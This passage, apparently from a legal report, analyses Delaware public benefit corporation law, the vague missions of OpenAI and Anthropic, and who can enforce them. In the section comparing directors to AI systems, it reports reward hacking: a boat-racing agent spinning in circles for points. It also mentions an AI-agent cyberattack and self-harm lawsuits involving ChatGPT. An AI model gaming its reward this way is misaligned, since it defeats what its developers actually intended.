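No other published decision seems to apply the balancing requirement to directors' conduct, and no court appears to have found a breach of it. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues say in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that there was no direct case law on PBCs before *Drakes Landing*. Greco and Guarnera call it the first "written decision" on directors' duties when a PBC changes control, which allows for an earlier oral ruling. There is no sign of an appeal as of early December 2026, so the Delaware Supreme Court has yet to address the issue.

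The scarcity of rulings over thirteen years has simpler explanations than generally good behavior by PBC directors. For most of that time, few large companies used the form. Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that are publicly traded or plan to be, compared with thousands of ordinary listed companies. The safe harbor also gives stockholders little reason to pay for a lawsuit.

### How lawyers read the decision

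Most of the commentary comes from law firms that advise companies and their boards. Wachtell Lipton (2026) says that the ruling confirms "substantial protections" for directors but that choosing the PBC form "is not a free pass". Akerman advises defendants to consider the safe harbor early and to point out plaintiffs' failure to seek company records. The firms broadly agree that boards should record how they considered all three interests. This is sensible advice, although the court did not require such a record from MPower.

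Cooley (2026) is clearer about how little the case proved. In its view, MPower won because the stockholders never properly alleged a failure to balance, not because the record contained evidence of any balancing. Glover and Korn also warn against reading too much into the ruling, because the complaint contained major concessions and the stockholders filed it without investigating first. A plaintiff who had obtained the minutes and found no mention of the mission would have a much stronger case.

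Cooley also advises companies to define their public benefit precisely, because a vague purpose makes it harder for directors to show whom they considered and why. This matters less under *Drakes Landing*, because directors do not have to prove that they balanced competing interests. Instead, the plaintiff has to allege specific facts showing that the directors were uninformed, which a vague purpose also makes harder. It is fairly easy to say what MPower's directors should have asked about student lending, but much harder to say what Anthropic's directors would have to overlook before a court could call them uninformed about the long-term benefit of humanity.

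## Can directors tell what "benefit all of humanity" asks of them?

A duty to benefit all of humanity gives directors only rough guidance. It rules out a few extreme choices, but in a hard case, such as whether to release a powerful and risky model, directors can honestly defend either answer. English judges objected to purposes this vague more than two centuries ago, and economists have a similar complaint about managers with several goals. Defenders of broad purposes reply that nobody can write exact instructions for a technology that doesn't exist yet.

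### How the wording has changed

OpenAI started with two descriptions of its purpose. One is in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation from December 8, 2015, which is included in the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) that OpenAI sent to California's charity regulator. The certificate stated that the nonprofit's purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. It also stated that the technology "will benefit the public" and that OpenAI would seek to make it open source "when applicable". It did not mention humanity or safety.

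Three days later, OpenAI announced a grander goal, to advance AI "in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", free of any need to make money. In the version now on its website, OpenAI (2015) also wants AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". That sentence originally ended "as is possible safely", and both MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) and Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced it with that ending that week. OpenAI evidently removed the safety limit later.

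The current wording comes from the 2018 Charter, where OpenAI describes its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and declares that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A policy statement can't create a fiduciary duty by itself, but the Charter is more specific than any of the legal documents. In it, OpenAI promises to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", and to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years.

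The nonprofit later adopted the Charter's phrase in its certificate. *Not for Private Gain* (April 2025), an open letter by legal experts, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees, quotes the amended purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI Group PBC has the same mission, as the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI requires. The memorandum refers to a "Public Benefit" article in the company's certificate that states the mission, and *Not for Private Gain*'s *November Update* confirms that this is the PBC's stated purpose.

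US nonprofits also describe their missions in yearly tax filings. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, collected OpenAI's descriptions:

| Tax year | Who or what benefits | Reference to safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2019 | "humanity as a whole" | Help the world build "safe AI technology" |
| 2020 | "humanity" | The same |
| 2021 | "humanity" | OpenAI itself will develop and deploy "safe AI technology" |
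| 2022–2023 | AI that "safely benefits humanity" | The same, plus the word "safely" |
| 2024 | "all of humanity" | None |

The 2024 filing, which became public in November 2025, cut several sentences down to the one in the certificate. Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, noted in *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* that the word "safely" was gone, and took this as a sign that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of safety. All the earlier filings mentioned safe AI somewhere, but only those for 2022 and 2023 contained the word "safely". Fortune (2026) wrongly reported that they all did.

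Deleting "safely" probably had little legal effect. As Willison notes, tax officials can compare a nonprofit's description of itself with its behavior. But directors' duties depend on the certificate, which already lacked the word when the open letter quoted it in April 2025.

Ebrahim's better argument is that the two boards will be hard to hold to safety because neither mission mentions it. But in a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) described its mission as "developing safe AGI for the benefit of humanity". Delaware's attorney general also treats safe development as part of the mission, according to Delaware News (2025). OpenAI would now struggle to argue that safety lies outside its purpose, though it could still argue about how much safety the purpose requires.

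Anthropic's first certificate promised "cultural, social and technological improvement." Anthropic later replaced that promise with wording that no longer lists the kinds of improvement that count and that adds a time horizon of unspecified length.

### What the words leave open

OpenAI's phrase describes a result, while Anthropic's mostly describes a way of working. No company can "ensure" that a technology benefits everyone, and OpenAI's chief executive seems to accept this, writing in *Our principles* that no AI lab can secure a good future alone (Altman, 2026). Anthropic's directors have a slightly easier job, because they can judge whether the company is developing AI responsibly by comparing its testing and security with other companies', though this won't help much if the whole industry is careless.

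OpenAI's phrase also covers only AGI, which OpenAI has defined in more than one way. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes the mission with a different definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A model could do most paid work without meeting that test. Read literally, the mission might not apply to a dangerous model that falls short of AGI. That would be odd, since the Charter says AI will change society before AGI arrives. Anthropic's certificate avoids this problem by using an even less precise term, "advanced AI".

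It also isn't clear that OpenAI's mission requires it to build AGI. Under the Charter, OpenAI would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. The open letter emphasizes this, quoting OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that the true mission is for AGI "to go well for humanity". On that view, OpenAI would not fail its mission by falling behind a careful competitor. But the Charter also says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge to have any influence, so a director who wants to race can cite the Charter too.

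"All of humanity" could mean people taken together, so that large gains for some can outweigh losses for others. It could also mean each person, so that the mission fails if anyone ends up worse off. Hardly any useful technology could pass the stricter test, because somebody usually loses a job. The looser one would let a company make a few countries very rich and ignore the rest.

OpenAI's other statements suggest something in between. In 2019 OpenAI worried about an economy that grows without improving people's lives, so it evidently did not think total wealth was enough. More recently, OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* calls for spreading both AI's benefits and power as widely as possible. The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025), an advisory group the company set up, warned that "all" too often ends up meaning "some".

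Future people make the counting harder. OpenAI's phrase has no time limit, and "long-term" could mean twenty years or a thousand. A director who includes everyone born in the next thousand years will give enormous weight to a tiny risk of human extinction, while one who thinks in decades will care more about patients who are ill today. Neither phrase covers animals, or AI systems themselves if they ever come to have interests.

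Directors can't tell from the phrases how much harm to some people a gain to others can justify. Altman writes that OpenAI will lean toward caution when it is uncertain and relax its limits as evidence comes in, and that it may someday have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". Directors can infer from this that they should be cautious when uncertain, but not how much empowerment to give up for a given gain in resilience.

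Theory suggests that directors won't find a measure of benefit to all of humanity by working harder. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) summarize a well-known result in economics that no coherent measure of social welfare can rest only on people's own assessments of how well off they are. Someone has to make a collective judgment about which values to pursue, and in a PBC this is in practice the board.

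Altman says that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes and not just AI labs, but he doesn't describe a process that would bind OpenAI. His principles also show how easily a broad mission can accommodate a business plan. For example, he explains OpenAI's huge spending on computing power as an expression of its belief in universal prosperity. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business* reports that he also explicitly reserves the right to change course, under his principle of "adaptability."

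### One model, two defensible answers

Suppose a company has built a model that would speed up medical research but also make it easier to break into computer systems. The board can release it now or wait six months while hospitals, banks and power companies fix their security flaws.

Suppose the directors agree that waiting to release a model would delay new treatments and lead to 10,000 deaths, and that a major cyberattack would kill 200,000 people. On a plain count of lives, they should wait if doing so would reduce the chance of an attack by more than 5 percentage points, since 5% of 200,000 is 10,000. One expert estimates the reduction at 2 points and another at 10. Nobody has released a model like this before, so there is no record to show who is right, and directors with the same values could disagree about whether to wait.

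In practice, the directors would also disagree about values. Under OpenAI's phrase, a director could vote for release because cures eventually reach people everywhere and the same model would help defenders find and repair weaknesses. Altman's stated goal of putting general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible" supports that vote. Another director could stress the word "all" and vote to wait, because the first patients to benefit would probably live in rich countries, while an attack would do the most damage to hospitals with old software and no security staff.

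Anthropic's phrase doesn't settle the decision either, because it allows directors to vote either way. They could wait, since a responsible developer deals with a known danger before release and a disaster could turn the public against AI for decades. But they could also release the system now, since medical discoveries build on one another, which makes an early start worth more over the long term, and a less careful competitor might soon release something similar anyway. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the purpose as giving the board "legal latitude" to weigh long- and short-term effects when it decides whether to deploy a system.

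Under OpenAI's rules, directors may consider only the mission in safety and security decisions. This would stop them from releasing the model just to meet a revenue target, but it wouldn't settle this example, because the arguments on both sides are about the mission.

The phrases do rule out some options. A board could hardly claim to benefit humanity by selling the model only to a government that planned to attack its neighbors, and Anthropic's board could not call an untested release responsible. But few boards would seriously consider either option.

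### Trusts for "benevolence and liberality"

The classic legal objection to vague purposes comes from an English inheritance dispute, *Morice v The Bishop of Durham*. A woman left what remained of her estate to the bishop, to spend on "such objects of benevolence and liberality" as he most approved of. Her next of kin asked a court to declare the gift void. According to the law report, the bishop denied any personal interest in the money, and the family's lawyers argued that no court could carry out such vague terms.

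The judge, Sir William Grant, agreed with the family in 1804. He reasoned that a court must be able to control a trust, since a trustee whom nobody can control is really an owner. Lord Eldon upheld the decision in 1805, explaining that if the bishop misused the money, the court could "neither reform maladministration, nor direct a due administration", because it would have no standard to apply.

Grant recognized an exception for charities in his 1804 judgment in *Morice v The Bishop of Durham*. A gift for a charitable purpose, "however general", does not fail for uncertainty, because the Crown or the court can decide how to use it. Charity has a legal meaning, which English courts developed from a statute of 1601 and which includes education and the relief of poverty. Benevolence is wider, so in 1944 the House of Lords struck down a gift to "charitable or benevolent" objects in *Chichester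 Diocesan Foundation v Simpson and others*. The gift would probably have survived if the wording had been "charitable and benevolent".

*Morice* doesn't invalidate a PBC's purpose, because a corporation is not a trust and its stockholders own it. But Eldon's practical complaint still applies, because a judge who had to decide whether releasing a model benefited humanity would have no definite standard to apply. Delaware mostly avoids the problem by giving directors a safe harbor, so judges rarely have to decide such questions.

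OpenAI's nonprofit falls within the exception because it is a charity. Its purpose can therefore be very broad, and Delaware's attorney general represents its beneficiaries, whom Delaware News identifies as "all of humanity". Anthropic's purpose is about as broad, but no charity controls the company.

The charity exception makes a vague gift valid, but not easier to follow. A court can decide which schools should receive an old bequest for education, but no court has drawn up a scheme for releasing AI models. Even the officials who supervise OpenAI's charity may prefer clearer law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over a 2026 cyberattack by OpenAI's AI agents, relied on unfair-competition and nuisance law, not on the mission.

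### Managers with several goals

Economists worry more about managers than about courts. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued in *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991) that a manager who must serve both stockholders and the community is answerable to neither. Vice Chancellor Will later raised the same worry about boards with competing interests.

Michael Jensen gave a more mathematical version in a 2001 article on stakeholder theory, the view that companies should serve everyone they affect. A company can't maximize both its profit and its market share. Both may rise at first, but eventually the company can win more customers only by cutting prices so far that it loses money. Its managers then need to know how much profit a point of market share is worth. Jensen thought that a company with several goals and no way to trade them off has, in effect, no goal.

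The balancing requirement has this problem. Directors could in principle give each option a score:

score = (*a* × stockholders' gain) + (*b* × affected people's gain) + (*c* × public benefit)

The statute doesn't set the weights *a*, *b* and *c*. If releasing a model is better on one item and delaying it is better on another, some positive weights will favor release and others will favor delay, so the directors can decide first and then choose weights that support the decision. When the public benefit is the good of humanity, the third item also requires its own weights, between patients and hospitals and between living people and future ones.

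Jensen's solution was to give managers a single goal, the long-run market value of the company. They could treat employees and customers well as a means to that end. This goal is much easier to check, but Jensen's claim that it also serves society assumes that companies don't harm outsiders or hold monopoly power. He left those problems to governments. A cyberattack on hospitals is one such harm, and unless the law makes the developer pay for it, market value is a poor guide to whether to release the model.

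That weakens Jensen's case for pursuing market value more than his concern about goals that are hard to measure. Market value may be the wrong goal for an AI developer, but humanity's benefit is still just as hard to measure.

### Why long agreements leave gaps

One reply to the vagueness objection is that every long-term agreement is vague somewhere. Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, start from the economic concept of a complete contingent contract, which specifies what the agent receives for every action in every situation. Real contracts fall far short of this because people can't foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and a court may be unable to verify what happened. Sometimes the parties leave a gap deliberately because they expect to know more later. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 leaves out what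 should happen if a hurricane destroys the crop.

Anthropic's founders could not have listed in 2021 the dangerous abilities that a model might have in 2026. More specific promises can also become outdated, as one of OpenAI's did. In its early tax filings, OpenAI said it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly. It dropped that sentence in 2018, and in its Charter that year it predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. Secrecy also helped OpenAI commercially, so its explanation deserves some suspicion, but a binding duty to publish everything could now be dangerous.

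Economists also have an answer to Jensen's preference for goals that are easy to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe work by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on agents with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Teachers paid according to test scores will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. A fixed salary may work better, even though it gives them less reason to raise scores. Similarly, a strong reward for raising the share price could draw directors' attention away from safety, which is harder to measure.

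On this theory, a company with a vague purpose should weaken its financial incentives. The PBC form doesn't do this, since directors can still own large amounts of stock. Anthropic partly addresses the problem by having financially disinterested trustees elect most of its board.

When an agreement leaves a gap, someone needs the authority to fill it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole that separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to control decisions in practice. A board may have the right to stop a release, but the engineers and executives know far more about the model. If they tell the directors only what supports a launch, they hold most of the real authority.

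The comparison with contracts is less favorable to PBCs than it first looks. Parties to an ordinary contract sign knowing that a neutral judge can fill its gaps. In a PBC the directors fill the gaps themselves, as if a sales contract let the seller settle every unclear term, and the safe harbor stops a judge from substituting a better answer.

### What a vague purpose can still do

Another reply is that courts don't need to know the right answer to review how people decide, as Delaware judges do when they apply the safe harbor. This review can catch a board that never discussed the company's purpose, but not one that discussed it and then reached a convenient conclusion.

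Vague standards can also become clearer with use. "Reasonable care" means little on its own, but courts have applied it to so many accidents that lawyers can often predict the result. Courts have no similar body of cases on what benefits humanity, and the safe harbor makes one unlikely to develop.

Companies could do some of this work by publishing what they think the purpose requires, before a hard decision arises. The Charter's promise to stop competing is a good example, because outsiders could tell fairly easily whether OpenAI had broken it. OpenAI has been less clear about other terms. Not for Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026) points out that OpenAI had never publicly explained which decisions it counts as "safety and security" issues, although its special rule for directors depends on that phrase.

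A purpose can also affect a company without anyone going to court. OpenAI used its mission to recruit from the start. In its 2015 announcement, after describing the nonprofit's goal and structure, OpenAI said it hoped "this is what matters most to the best in the field". Researchers who join for the mission may object or leave when the company seems to abandon it. It's hard to know how many joined for that reason, since OpenAI also offered interesting work with famous colleagues.

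Critics can also use the stated purpose in their arguments. The April 2025 open letter relied heavily on the certificate's wording to argue that OpenAI should not remove the nonprofit's control. Its signatories could ask whether a restructuring would help to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, and demand an answer in those terms. If OpenAI were an ordinary company, they would have had to rely on general appeals to ethics or on other laws. Such arguments have influence only if somebody inside the company or in government cares about the answer.

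### The comparison with AI systems

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield used contracts to understand AI, but AI can also help us understand contracts. Developers train many AI systems with a reward function, a rule that scores the system's behavior, and they often leave out of it something they care about. OpenAI once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to spin in circles hitting targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that such mistakes are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", just as gaps in contracts are.

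Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot with a human worker, each rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase later appears in the way, the robot will knock it over, because nothing in its reward function mentions vases. The worker's contract doesn't mention vases either, but the worker will walk around it, because law and custom fill the gap. The worker knows that breaking the vase would be wrong and could mean paying for it or losing the job. They conjecture that AI systems will also need to draw on norms from outside their reward functions.

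*Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) treats aligning AI with human goals as a version of the principal-agent problem, in which one party must get another to act on its behalf. The description seems to fit directors too, since they act for others in situations that nobody foresaw and need outside norms to fill the gaps in their instructions. A goal that is easy to measure can also draw their attention away from one that isn't.

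The analogy fails in an important way, however. The boat-racing system pursued a precise target too literally, whereas directors with a duty to humanity have a target so loose that they can fit almost any decision to it. They understand that they shouldn't cause harm in pursuit of their goal, but they may have a financial reason to persuade themselves that the harm benefits humanity. Making the purpose more precise would reduce that freedom, at the risk that directors would pursue it too literally, as the boat-racing system pursued points.

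Outside norms also help less when a question is new. Almost everyone agrees that people shouldn't break vases, at least in ordinary circumstances, but there is no comparable agreement about how much cyberattack risk is worth accepting for faster medical research. A board that looks to custom for an answer will find little guidance.

Finally, the person who hired the worker can explain what the contract meant, change it, or hire somebody else. A developer can usually correct an AI system similarly, by retraining it. But humanity can't meet to tell Anthropic's or OpenAI's directors that they have misunderstood its interests, and Delaware law gives it no vote on replacing them.

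## Who can enforce the purpose of a Delaware public benefit corporation?

Only stockholders who own enough stock can sue the directors of a Delaware PBC for failing to balance the three interests. At a listed company such as Anthropic, $2 million worth is enough. At a private company such as OpenAI, plaintiffs need 2% of all the shares, worth about $25 billion. Customers, employees and the public have no such claim, and a state attorney general has little power over the purpose of a PBC that no charity controls.

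| Who | Legal route | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholders above the threshold | Suit over the balancing requirement | An injunction, rarely money |
| Any stockholder | Inspection of company records | Board minutes and papers, usually in confidence |
| State attorney general | Consumer protection law or, in extreme cases, a suit to dissolve the company | Penalties or a court order |
| Investors who relied on false statements | Securities law | Money for losses on the stock |
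| A party to a contract | Suit for breach | Money or an order to perform |
| Customers, employees and the public | Nothing under the PBC statute | Claims under other laws, such as those on injuries |

### The ownership threshold

Section 367, in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, limits who can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. On the day they sue, the plaintiffs must own, individually or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares. If the company trades on a national stock exchange, they need only the lesser of 2% and shares with a market value of $2 million.

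Delaware sets no such threshold for derivative suits at ordinary corporations, in which a stockholder sues on the company's behalf, according to Open Casebook. Before 2020, section 367 mentioned only derivative suits, as the Delaware Code's *§ 367 Derivative suits* (2019) shows, so a small stockholder might have avoided its threshold by suing in his or her own name. The current wording covers both derivative suits and suits in a stockholder's own name.

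Anthropic's stock market listing made the threshold far easier to meet. In May 2026 the company raised money at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026), which made a 2% stake worth about $19.3 billion. That figure is approximate because the 2% test is based on the number of shares, and different classes of stock can have different values. After the listing, $2 million of stock was enough. At the November offering price of $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026), that is about 24,100 shares. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares in the offering, so a plaintiff would need roughly one in every 47,000 of them.

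The number of shares a plaintiff needs falls as the share price rises. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Rao, reported selling 830,000 shares on November 27 at about $90 to $92 each (Rao, 2026, *SEC Form 4*). At $90, a plaintiff would need about 22,200 shares. By December 4 the stock was about 45% above the offer price (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*), which lowers the number to about 16,600.

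OpenAI is still private, so the $2 million alternative doesn't apply. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) puts the latest valuation at $1.25 trillion, 2% of which is $25 billion. That funding round was still incomplete on December 1. At the earlier valuation of $852 billion, reported in CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, 2% would be about $17 billion.

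Very few OpenAI stockholders can meet the threshold alone. The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft can, since each held roughly a quarter of the company after the October 2025 restructuring, but the Foundation can replace the directors instead, and Microsoft invested mainly for commercial reasons. If OpenAI lists its shares, anyone with $2 million of stock could meet the threshold. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) now expects the listing in the first half of 2027.

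Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo say the threshold is meant to limit these lawsuits to people with an appreciable stake. It no longer does that at the largest companies. Anthropic went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. The $2 million threshold is about 0.00013% of that, and a hundred people with $20,000 of stock each could meet it together.

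### What stockholders could win

Stockholders who meet the threshold can sue, but they still have to overcome the safe harbor. If the directors had no conflict of interest, the stockholders would normally have to ask for an injunction instead of damages.

A judge would probably not order a board to release a model or withhold it, since the statute leaves that choice to the directors. A more realistic injunction would pause a decision until the board had considered the interest it ignored. The directors could then reach the same decision again and document their deliberations better.

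Timing makes even this hard to get. A company can launch a model on the day it announces it, and a court can do little about a launch that has already happened. In *Drakes Landing*, the court declined to speed up the case. A large merger would be easier to challenge, because it usually takes months to close.

Section 367 also leaves the usual conditions for derivative suits in place. The plaintiff must have owned stock at the time of the decision, so a critic can't buy $2 million of Anthropic shares after a reckless launch and bring a derivative suit over it. Stockholders must also first ask the board to sue, or show that the directors couldn't judge the request fairly. They often argue that the directors couldn't because they might have to pay damages themselves. Section 365(c) weakens that argument for PBCs, because directors without a conflict of interest are unlikely to owe anything.

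Stockholders who want more profit can use section 367 just as easily as those who care about the mission. A hedge fund could claim that Anthropic delays its products so often that the board has stopped pursuing stockholders' financial interests. Many funds could easily meet a $2 million threshold, and they have a financial reason to sue. The *Drakes Landing* plaintiffs also sued over money.

A plaintiff who cared about the mission, such as a charitable foundation, a rich critic or a group of employees, would have to pay for an expensive lawsuit that is unlikely to produce damages. Anthropic's employees are perhaps the most plausible plaintiffs, since some own a great deal of stock and know how the company makes decisions. But they would be suing their own employer, and winning could lower the value of their shares.

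Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo raise the possibility of a "double derivative" suit, in which a stockholder of a parent company sues on behalf of a subsidiary that the parent owns or controls. If an ordinary corporation bought a PBC, the parent's stockholders might use such a suit to enforce the PBC's purpose without owning 2% of its shares. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo think the courts' requirements may make this largely impracticable. Section 367 is a further obstacle because it requires the plaintiffs to own shares of the PBC itself. This kind of suit wouldn't help with OpenAI, because its controlling parent is a nonprofit without stockholders.

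### Could Anthropic's trust sue?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects most of Anthropic's directors, but it probably can't bring a balancing suit alone. Before the public offering, the trust owned a single share of Class T stock, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which is far less than 2% of a company with billions of shares.

The trust would therefore have to rely on the $2 million test. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that Class T stock has no economic rights, so its owner gets no dividends and no share of the proceeds if the company is sold. The stock also has no market, since a different class trades on Nasdaq, so it seems to have no market value.

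The trust probably can't sue alone, though no court has tested this. A lawyer for the trust could argue that the right to choose most of the board of a trillion-dollar company must be worth more than $2 million to somebody, and Section 367 doesn't say that the shares a plaintiff counts must belong to the listed class. But "market value" normally means a price that buyers and sellers would agree on, and a court would have trouble finding one for a share that exists to keep control away from buyers.

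The trust could still sue alongside someone who owns $2 million of ordinary shares. It might also buy that many shares itself, if its trust agreement, which isn't public, allows it to. In most disputes, however, the trust would have little reason to go to court, because it can generally remove the directors it elected without proving that they broke the law, as it would have to do before a judge could order anything.

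The Class F share held by Anthropic's founders raises the same question. It also has no economic rights, though it carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The founders can sue without it if they own enough ordinary stock.

### Customers, employees and the public

Two parts of the statute prevent anyone who doesn't own stock from enforcing the purpose. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to the purpose's beneficiaries, and section 367 requires every plaintiff in a balancing suit to own stock. Customers can sue only by becoming stockholders, no matter how many of them there are.

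The exclusion of beneficiaries is easier to defend when the purpose is very broad. If everyone who might benefit from Anthropic's purpose could sue, the plaintiffs could include all of humanity, and they would want different things. A patient waiting for a new medicine could sue to speed up a model's release, while a hospital worried about cyberattacks could sue to delay it. Directors could face a lawsuit whatever they decided, and judges would have to make the choices that the statute leaves to boards.

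The drawback is that the people with the most at stake cannot enforce the purpose. A stockholder who dislikes how a PBC treats its purpose can sell the shares, but someone living near a hospital that loses its computers has no similar way to avoid the consequences.

That person may still have a claim under other laws. OpenAI faces several wrongful-death lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to self-harm and violence, according to Fortune (2026). The plaintiffs can win damages if they prove that a product or a careless act caused a particular injury. They don't have to prove anything about the company's mission, although they might cite its public promises as evidence that it knew how careful it should be. The threat of damages gives any AI developer a reason to avoid harm, whether or not it is a PBC, but doesn't help much with risks that haven't yet hurt anyone.

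Employment and whistleblower laws give employees some protection but don't let them enforce the balancing requirement. Anthropic created Class E stock for employees other than the founders, but the stock has no economic rights and its holders vote only on certain matters, so it doesn't obviously help them sue.

### Inspecting company records

Section 220 of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets a stockholder inspect a company's records for a proper purpose, which means one reasonably related to owning the stock. Investigating possible wrongdoing is a proper purpose if the stockholder can show a "credible basis" for suspecting it. This standard of proof is low, but it requires more than a hunch.

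There is no minimum holding for requesting records, so someone with one share of Anthropic can ask for them. The LTBT presumably can too, since it holds a single Class T share. Its trustees could give as their reason that they want to know how the directors they elect are performing.

Delaware narrowed the right in March 2025. Stockholders had sometimes obtained executives' emails when formal records were inadequate. The law now lists the records a company must normally provide, which include:

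- the certificate of incorporation and bylaws;
- minutes of board and committee meetings;
- materials that the board or a committee received in connection with its decisions;
- recent financial statements and communications to stockholders generally;
- questionnaires about the independence of directors and officers.

Stockholders must describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. If a company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent. To get anything else, such as emails, a stockholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those particular records are essential.

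Suppose a company releases a model and a newspaper reports that its safety team objected. A stockholder could probably get the minutes of the board meeting where the release was approved and the slides the directors saw. If the objection appears in neither, that is useful evidence that the directors did not know about it. The safety team's own messages would be much harder to get, even if they show why the objection never reached the board. The 2025 changes therefore make it harder to find out whether executives kept something from the directors.

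The ownership threshold for balancing suits may also affect inspections. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *AmerisourceBergen v. Lebanon County* (2020) that stockholders seeking records generally don't have to show that the wrongdoing they suspect would support a lawsuit. But it left room to deny inspection to a stockholder who wants the records only to sue and has no standing to do so. A person with ten Anthropic shares would be wise to give another purpose as well, such as raising the matter with the board or other stockholders.

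Stockholders who use this right get only documents, which companies usually insist they keep confidential. But using it costs less than a full lawsuit, and *Drakes Landing*, where the stockholders had not used it, gives future plaintiffs a strong reason to do so first.

A stockholder may also be able to demand the biennial statement on the public benefit. Section 367 applies only to suits over the balancing requirement, and the duty to report is in a different section. On the plain wording, a holder of one share could ask a court to order a missing statement. The court would be less likely to help a stockholder who received a statement but thought it too flattering, because the board sets its own objectives and standards.

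### State attorneys general

An attorney general's power over a company's purpose depends largely on whether a charity is involved. States supervise charities on behalf of the public, which is why the attorneys general of Delaware and California could negotiate conditions for OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. No charity controls Anthropic, so neither attorney general has a similar role there.

The PBC statute gives the attorney general no role in enforcing the balancing requirement. Read literally, section 367 rules out a suit by the attorney general, because it requires plaintiffs to own stock and makes no exception for the state. A state pension fund with $2 million of Anthropic shares could sue, but only as an investor.

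The Delaware attorney general has some older powers over every Delaware corporation. Under section 284 of the general corporation law, the attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a company's certificate of incorporation if the company has abused, misused or failed to use its corporate powers. Under section 124, the attorney general can seek an order to stop a company from conducting business it has no authority to conduct.

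In theory, a PBC that had completely abandoned its purpose might be misusing the form, but it's hard to imagine a court dissolving Anthropic on that basis. Courts reserve revocation for serious abuse, such as a company that exists mainly to commit fraud, and dissolving a business worth more than $1 trillion would hurt its employees, customers and stockholders. An order under section 124 would be less drastic, but building and selling AI models is plainly the kind of business that Anthropic's certificate authorizes, even if the company does it carelessly.

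Consumer protection law is more useful. State officials can sue companies that deceive customers or compete unfairly, and seek civil penalties and injunctions without owning stock. If a company advertised that it tested every model for dangerous abilities and then skipped the tests, an attorney general could sue over the false claim. California's lawsuit over the cyberattack by OpenAI's agents is partly of this kind.

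These powers would apply to a conventional AI company in the same way. PBC status may make a small difference, because a company that publicly claims to serve humanity gives officials more statements to check. Attorneys general also have a political reason to act that most stockholders lack, because attorneys general are usually elected and voters notice when a product harms people. They are more likely to act after a scandal than over a quiet change in a board's priorities.

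### Securities claims over mission statements

Federal securities law bans false or misleading statements that matter to investors. It applies to both PBCs and ordinary companies, and investors and the government can bring a claim without holding 2% of the stock or $2 million worth of it.

Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5, the main antifraud rule, must show that the company intentionally or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important. They must also show that they relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Section 11 of the Securities Act is easier to use for shares sold in a public offering. Buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them, but they must show they bought shares issued in that offering.

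Broad mission statements rarely support either claim, because courts tend to treat them as puffery, meaning statements too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. Investors sued Goldman Sachs over statements such as "our clients' interests always come first", arguing that the bank had hidden conflicts of interest. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that judges should consider how generic a statement is when they decide whether it affected the share price. In 2023 an appeals court ended the case as a class action because it found that the bank's general statements did not closely enough match the specific bad news that later lowered the share price.

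Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes Anthropic's similarly general statement in its filings that it will "strive to help bring humanity safely" into an era of powerful AI. It would be hard to prove that a company wasn't striving. Ortutay also recalls that Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, though the motto wasn't legally binding.

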